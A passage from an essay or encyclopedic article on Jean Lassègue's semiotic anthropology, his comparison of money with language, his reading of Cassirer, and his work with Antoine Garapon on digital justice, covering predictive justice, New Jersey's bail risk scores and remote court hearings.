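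Lassègue had already applied the approach to the origin of language, with the psychologist Victor Rosenthal and the linguist Yves-Marie Visetti. They oppose what they call neo-Darwinian accounts, in which language spread because it was useful to individuals. In Robin Dunbar's version, language helped people form coalitions, and in Jean-Louis Dessalles's, people traded information for status. Lassègue and his colleagues object that such accounts treat language as the transfer of information between individuals who already have something to say, and measure its advantages as if these existed apart from social life. In their own account, language developed together with myth and ritual, in groups that exchanged gifts, made alliances and imposed penalties. In *The practical and the mythical in the evolution of language* (2006), they add that adaptation can hardly explain the meaning and effects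 of coinage, print or the World Wide Web.

Lassègue and colleagues are right that an invention can create needs that nobody had before. But this is compatible with natural selection, which often gives old traits new uses. Feathers, for instance, probably kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly. A theory of public signs also has to explain why human children learn a grammar while apes raised among people do not, and that difference must lie partly in the individual. They accept that individuals need suitable dispositions. They call their model a "supervised fiction", closer to a thought experiment than to a reconstruction of what happened, so it can't yet compete with the accounts they reject.

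The model is what they call a symbolic economy, in which people assign and pass on roles and values through signs that take shape in the process. It builds on a comparison between money and language:

| Function | Money | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Buyers and sellers set provisional prices by comparing goods | Speakers give words a value in context, by contrast with other words |
| Payment | Creates creditors, debtors and obligations | Creates speakers, addressees and commitments |
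| Circulation | Turns goods into commodities | Sorts experience into objects, actions and qualities |
| Reserve and trust | Savings, with states and banks as guarantors | Vocabulary and proverbs, with authoritative speakers as guarantors |

In *A critical analysis of the comparison between money and language*, Lassègue and colleagues name the main limits of the comparison. A person who spends a coin no longer has it, while a speaker can use the same word again. Words combine into structured sentences, but coins can only be added, divided or converted. Lassègue and colleagues also warn against thinking of money only in terms of trade, since in archaic societies it served mostly to meet social obligations. People used shells and polished axes, for example, for marriage payments, fines and compensation.

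Some simple computer models show how money could emerge from barter. Each agent tries to acquire goods it expects others to want, whether or not it needs them, and a few goods become something close to money. Lassègue and colleagues find these models interesting but incomplete, because they start with ready-made goods and individuals and leave out groups, roles and institutions.

In *Technical activity as a symbolic form comparing money and language* (2012), Lassègue uses the same comparison to ask in what sense technical activity is a symbolic form. He treats money as a technology and language as the "paradigmatic" symbolic form. In the later book, he denies that language is the foundation of the other forms. The two claims are compatible because a model example does not have to be a foundation.

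Lassègue has since worked on the subject with other Cassirer scholars. The 2024 centenary issue, edited by Aarnes and colleagues, covers topics from universal grammar to cave art. In October 2025 the same editors published *Anthropologie sémiotique* (Aarnes, Lassègue and Meland, 2025), in which the philosopher Fabien Capeillères looks for mythical thinking in *Dobbs v. Jackson*, the US Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling. In his own article, Lassègue asks what an "extension of the Erlangen programme" could mean in philosophy, which is a good question for his whole approach. In geometry, one can write down the transformations and check what they leave unchanged. The transformations of myths and languages are much harder to specify, and the extension remains an analogy until someone does so.

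### Is this still Cassirer?

Pérez Fajardo calls the book clear, deep and well documented, and raises no objection to its reading of Cassirer. He particularly values its conclusion that knowledge has a collective character, which appears when evocation and objectification spread meanings and make them last.

Lassègue's reading is hard to reconcile with Cassirer's lasting belief that culture culminates in science, where the mind fully recognises its own freedom to create symbols. Lassègue emphasises the plurality and independence of the symbolic forms, and finds in Cassirer a cosmopolitanism that reaches the universal through cultural variety. Lassègue and colleagues partly concede the problem in a footnote, which says that Cassirer tends to see myth as a lingering layer of the mind that rational thought will eventually cover.

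The remark about spirit and letter in the 2013 paper can serve as a reply. It works for semiotic anthropology, because that is Lassègue's own theory and he can leave out whatever he finds restricting. It works less well for the book, which presents the move from Kant to signs as Cassirer's own. Lassègue seems to be right that Cassirer made this move, but he goes partly beyond Cassirer in reading him as saying that culture has no highest form.

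### Computing as a technique

In the 2009 article, Lassègue and his colleagues argue that a procedure becomes a technique when people take it out of the field where it arose and use it for any number of other purposes. They give agriculture, writing and computing as examples. A technique isn't necessarily a new symbolic form, and it regains a symbolic meaning of its own only when people interpret it. The book goes further and treats technology as a symbolic form.

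Lassègue has worked at the Centre Georg Simmel, a research centre whose *Séminaire « Formes symboliques »* (2021) applied semiotic anthropology to politics and the digital, and raised the question of whether "cyberspace" is a contradiction in terms.

Coinage began as a way to pay and ended up changing what people counted as useful and whom they trusted. Lassègue regards computing as a kind of writing, so he can argue that it has a similar power and can change the signs through which a society makes its norms. The theory allows for this change, but only particular cases can show that it has happened. In one small case, lenders introduced credit scores to estimate the risk of a loan, and some landlords now use them to decide who is a suitable tenant.

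## How did he come to write about law, and what does he say?

Lassègue came to law through Garapon's institute, the Institut des hautes études sur la justice (IHEJ). He and Garapon argue that software imposes its own rules, which they call digital legality, and that these rules compete with the law.

Garapon had studied the symbols of justice long before he wrote about computers. His doctoral thesis was on courtroom ritual, and in June 2016 he led an official report on the symbolism of the future Paris courthouse. Lassègue, whose book on Cassirer came out that year, studied how signs come to bind the people who share them. La Rosa credits Lassègue with the mathematical and semiotic side of *Justice digitale* in the preface to Benisty's volume. The preface and Garapon's 2018 interview describe what each man contributed to the book, but not how they met.

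The IHEJ made the subject part of its programme. In the foreword to Sontag Koenig's *Impact du numérique sur la justice* (2024), the institute's successor counts both of their French books as the institute's work, along with a seminar on law and mathematics of about twenty sessions between 2018 and 2021. The Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas announced in a notice, *Justice digitale* (2018), that the authors would present the first book to its lawyers on 24 May 2018, a month after it came out.

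Lassègue's talk "What is AI?" was scheduled for 27 June in Strasbourg, hosted by the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body that advises governments on their courts. The programme, CEPEJ's *Artificial intelligence and judicial systems* (2018), complains that people kept repeating technological vocabulary that few of them understood, and asks how anyone could make policy that way. In December 2018 CEPEJ adopted its *Charte éthique européenne d'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle dans les systèmes judiciaires* (2018). One of its principles is that judges must be able to go back to the data behind a result and must remain free to depart from that result. In his 2019 article on AI, Lassègue answered the question in his talk's title, writing that the purpose of AI is to confirm the view of the world as letters and numbers that computing had already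 spread.

### The argument of *Justice digitale*

Garapon and Lassègue start from the claim that code is a new form of writing, and they call its arrival a graphic revolution. A program is a text that a machine carries out whether or not anyone understands it, whereas a statute on paper has no effect until someone reads and applies it. In the introduction to their second book, they trace this writing to the late nineteenth-century crisis in the foundations of mathematics, which Hilbert's formalism was meant to end. They call the revolution "symbolic" because it changes how people use the signs they have instituted together, and changes all their norms as well.

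The next step in the argument is that code produces norms. Digital legality is a system of constraints that makes an action "correct" for a computer. Suppose a court's website rejects any claim without a fixed address. Homeless people can't file, even though no statute excludes them, and there is no clerk to persuade. The American jurist Lawrence Lessig summed this up as "code is law".

In his interview with Fronza and Caruso, Garapon gave the phrase another meaning. Software can find regularities in past judgments that neither the judges nor the legislature had noticed. If it shows that courts usually award about €8,000 in a certain kind of dispute, lawyers will settle near that figure and judges will hesitate to depart from it. The figure then binds people in practice, though nobody enacted it. Garapon combined this with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's saying that the law is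 what judges decide in practice. On that view, engineers who calculate what judges do are stating the law, and they bring a private, commercial logic into a public decision.

Predictive justice also replaces interpretation with correlation. When an employee sues over a dismissal, a judge asks whether the employer had a legally recognised ground, and interprets the rule on dismissal in light of others, such as the ban on discrimination. Software trained on past judgments looks for whatever correlated with winning, which might include the town where the court sits. The town is not a legal reason for the decision, but it may help predict the result. Garapon concluded that the distinction between law and fact disappears, because the program treats both a rule and a postcode as data.

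Finally, a calculation that doesn't need anyone to be present takes the place of the hearing. In a passage that Benisty quotes, Garapon and Lassègue compare the traditional trial to classical theatre, with its unity of time, place and action. The parties, lawyers, witnesses and public meet in one room, commit themselves fully to the contest, and leave with the matter concluded.

Garapon did not expect machines to replace judges, but he worried about what he called a herd effect. A French start-up offered to tell a judge how a hundred colleagues would decide the same case, and a judge who learns that seventy of them would rule one way may follow them. He added that the same figure might bring out a judge's courage to dissent. He compared the digital to the watch and the railway, inventions that people learned to live with, and said the task was to "civilise" it.

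### Bail in New Jersey

New Jersey is a good place to test the argument, because anyone can look up how its risk score works. In January 2017 the state almost abolished money bail and began to use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that a private foundation had developed from hundreds of thousands of past cases. It uses age, the current charge and the defendant's record, and leaves out race, income and address. One of its scales estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date:

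| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge was pending at the time of the alleged offence | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more |
| A missed court date more than two years ago | 1 |

The total, from 0 to 7, converts to a scale from 1 (lowest risk) to 6. For example, a man of 30 who had a charge pending (1 point), has one old conviction for a minor offence (1 point) and missed one court date last year (2 points) gets 4 points, which converts to a 4 on the scale.

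Another scale, also from 1 to 6, estimates the risk of a new arrest. The same man gets three points for the pending charge and one each for the conviction and the missed court date. These five points again convert to a score of 4. If he were 22, his age would add two points and raise his score to 5. A separate flag marks a higher risk of violence.

Court staff use the scores and the charge to recommend release, release under some level of supervision, or no release. The judge then decides, and must explain any departure from the recommendation in writing. To keep a defendant in jail until trial, the judge normally needs a request from the prosecutor and must hold a hearing, with a defence lawyer present, on whether any conditions of release would be enough.

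The score fits the account of correlation well. A 4 means that people with similar records missed court at a certain rate, but it doesn't explain why this man would. The rule on explanations also supports the worry about a herd effect, since a judge must give special reasons to reject the recommendation but not to follow it.

But the example fits the rest of the argument less well. Under bail law a judge already has to make a forecast, so the score replaces the judge's hunch more than the judge's reading of the law. The hearing still takes place. The tool also depends little on a new form of writing, because a clerk could add up the points on paper. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess was already scoring Illinois prisoners for parole on 21 facts about them. Garapon himself said in the interview that the American practice was not really new, though the digital had given it a great push.

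There is also evidence that algorithms can predict defendants' conduct better than judges do. CNRS Le Journal's *La justice à l'heure des algorithmes et du big data* reports on a February 2017 study of bail decisions, in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated the use of such an algorithm. In the simulation, using it could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by about a quarter without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by about 40 per cent without more crime. Nobody knows what the people whom judges had jailed would have done if released, so the researchers compared strict and lenient judges who had received similar cases. That makes the result credible, though a simulation can't show how real judges would use the tool.

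Garapon's example was COMPAS, a program used in several American states to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. He called it well made, but objected that it projects past accusations against a defendant into the future and reproduces racial prejudice. He also cited research by Angèle Christin of Stanford, who found that judges hardly used the software even where it was supposed to be compulsory. This weakens the claim that such scores bind judges in practice. How far they do so seems to depend on each court's rules and habits, so finding out requires observing courts rather than reasoning from the nature of code.

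### Law and shared space

*Le numérique contre le politique* moves from the courts to law in general. Garapon and Lassègue argue that law ultimately rests on a shared space and that digital legality does without one, which they call despatialisation. They describe space as the repressed subject of legal studies, because jurists take it for granted and treat the written text as the whole of the law.

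Garapon and Lassègue's argument relies on a distinction between space and what they call spatiality. Space is geometry, a neutral background in which one can measure distances. Spatiality is the space that people build together to live in. They take from Cassirer the idea that in spatiality, meaning comes before the structure of space. Their example, from the sociologist Georg Simmel, is a door. It closes off a piece of the continuous world as a home, but the people inside can open it at any time, so it both separates and connects.

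A courtroom works in much the same way. The judge sits higher than everyone else, the two sides face the bench at the same distance, and the public watches from behind. Even people who have never read a procedural code can see from this that neither side is in charge. On a larger scale, a border marks where one country's law stops. But a platform's rules apply to a user's account across borders, and its owner can change them overnight. Garapon (2022) later adds that law needs rulers who agree to submit to forms and institutions that restrain their force. A platform's owner is under no such restraint unless a state imposes it.

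Their example from the courts is remote hearings, which they discuss in a chapter titled "An event without experience". In one heading they ask whether symbolic efficacy can be downloaded. They complain that people on a video link cannot see the whole room, that the hearing is no longer a public gathering in person, and that communication is reduced to information. Most of all, they miss "looking together", the public's shared attention to the same scene.

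The sociologist Benoit Bastard gives a small piece of evidence for this in the CNRS article. French civil judges used to call lawyers in to check that their cases were moving forward. Each check took a few minutes, but dozens of lawyers waited half a day outside the courtroom, where they discussed cases and sometimes quietly negotiated a settlement. When the courts moved these checks online, the conversations began to disappear. The corridor had not been designed for negotiation, so nobody thought to provide another place for it. Bastard did not know whether the change was good or bad for justice.

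The history of video hearings in France complicates the argument. Sontag Koenig explains that the courts first used them to link mainland France with its overseas territories. In 2007 France closed many local courts, and in return the law allowed hearings across several courtrooms joined by video. In civil cases, all the parties must consent. In criminal cases, where special rules apply, video spread to every stage of the process within ten years, and the pandemic then made it routine. So many people had already lost access to a local courtroom, and video restored some of that access.

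Court proceedings on paper can also do without a shared space, and they don't require a computer. IERDJ's *Recherches récemment publiées* (2026) summarises a November 2025 study by Aurélie Bergeaud-Wetterwald and Anaïs Danet on French proceedings in which the court decides from the written file, without a hearing. In a video hearing, a human judge still listens and interprets the law, so despatialisation and rule by code are separate problems, though they can occur together. Garapon and Lassègue are most persuasive about what people lose when they no longer meet, and less so when they name digital writing as the cause, since the wish to save money explains much of the French case.

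The Council of Europe's guide to remote hearings recommends a balanced use of them, provided the technology improves people's access to justice and does not obstruct it. Jurists have come to associate despatialisation mainly with Garapon, whom the Italian article *La despazializzazione della giustizia* credits with the concept.

### *Digital Justice*

The English book combines the graphic revolution from the first French book with the contrast between territory and digital legality from the second. In June 2026 a bookseller's notice for Garapon and Lassègue still listed it as unpublished. The book's central question is now whether digitising the law is a good way to make it impartial. It also covers how automated systems can be integrated into the social space in which law operates. This is a more constructive aim than the title *Le numérique contre le politique* suggests, and closer to Garapon's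 wish to civilise the digital.

### Criticism and replies

Lawyers outside France took up *Justice digitale* quickly. In November 2018 Della Morte introduced it to Italian readers in *L'algoritmo in tribunale*, asking whether digital technology would colonise law next, after health care.

Emanuela Fronza, one of the two jurists who had interviewed Garapon, reviewed the book for the *International Journal of Law in Context*. In her review, *Justice Digitale* (Fronza, 2019), she writes that databases have radically changed the work of lawyers and judges. In the interview, she and Caruso had described a new "myth" that algorithms are neutral and could do away with the fallible judge.

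If people believe in such a myth, they may defer to a figure they can't check, much as they once deferred to a judge in robes. That would count against the claim that digital writing strips social life of its symbols. Lassègue's own theory also gives reason to doubt that claim. He holds that a technique gains a symbolic meaning once people interpret it, so we would expect the algorithm to acquire an aura of its own. Garapon told Fronza and Caruso that certainty, predictability and neutrality had to be redefined, and that people now had to explain why they preferred a human authority with all its weaknesses. He thus accepts that the algorithm has prestige, and treats this as a reason to argue openly for human judges.

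Garapon and Lassègue say that the value of a rule depends partly on the possibility of suspending it, for example to respect fundamental rights, and that a law which determined everything would be inhuman. Benisty objects that they praise the judge's freedom too much. On the European continent, a judge mainly applies general rules that elected legislators have made. If judges can set those rules aside in the name of increasingly numerous and vague rights, political power may end up subject to the whims of a few people.

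Garapon's description in the interview is more modest and easier to defend. He said that applying a rule always means interpreting it, and so sometimes changing it very slightly. Benisty accepts something close to this, since he too thinks that a law that developed mechanically would contain the seed of totalitarianism. They still disagree about how much freedom judges should have, which lawyers argued about long before computers.

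The software that Garapon and Lassègue had in mind in 2018 produced percentages, but a current language model can draft a judgment that states the rule, applies it to the facts and responds to the losing side's arguments. The result no longer shows the contrast between interpretation and correlation, so anyone who relies on that contrast has to show that a machine's reasons are worse because of how it produces them. Garapon had a better argument, taken from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, that a trial calls for a human commitment. A judge who signs a decision is publicly accountable for it, regardless of how good the draft was.

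European institutions still reserve judicial decisions for people. IERDJ (2026), a conference volume on cyberjustice from April 2026, says the new tools are valuable because they give judges, prosecutors and victims a further level of understanding, not because they replace the human power to decide. Its standard is the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation, uses machine learning for the more modest task of finding and removing people's names from decisions before it publishes them. Under the European Union's AI Act, systems that help judges research or interpret the facts and the law are classed as high-risk.

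In *L'empire numérique*, Lassègue and Longo concede that they are especially sensitive to the threat some digital tools pose to the rule of law because they have always worked in rich Western countries. But few people in the world enjoy the rule of law. Where corruption is endemic or social conflict acute, many people welcome digital tools to deliver justice, and Lassègue and Longo think this probably reflects a demand for emancipation that one should listen to. Their concession also affects all three of Lassègue's books with Garapon.

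*Justice digitale* compares software with a trial in which everyone meets in one room before an attentive judge. Given the concession, someone whose local judge takes bribes, or whose case will wait ten years, has to compare the software with that judge or that delay instead. An online procedure with fixed rules could be fairer than either, even without any ritual, but it could also leave that person with a private company's rules and nobody to appeal to. The outcome depends on who writes the rules and whether a court can review them.
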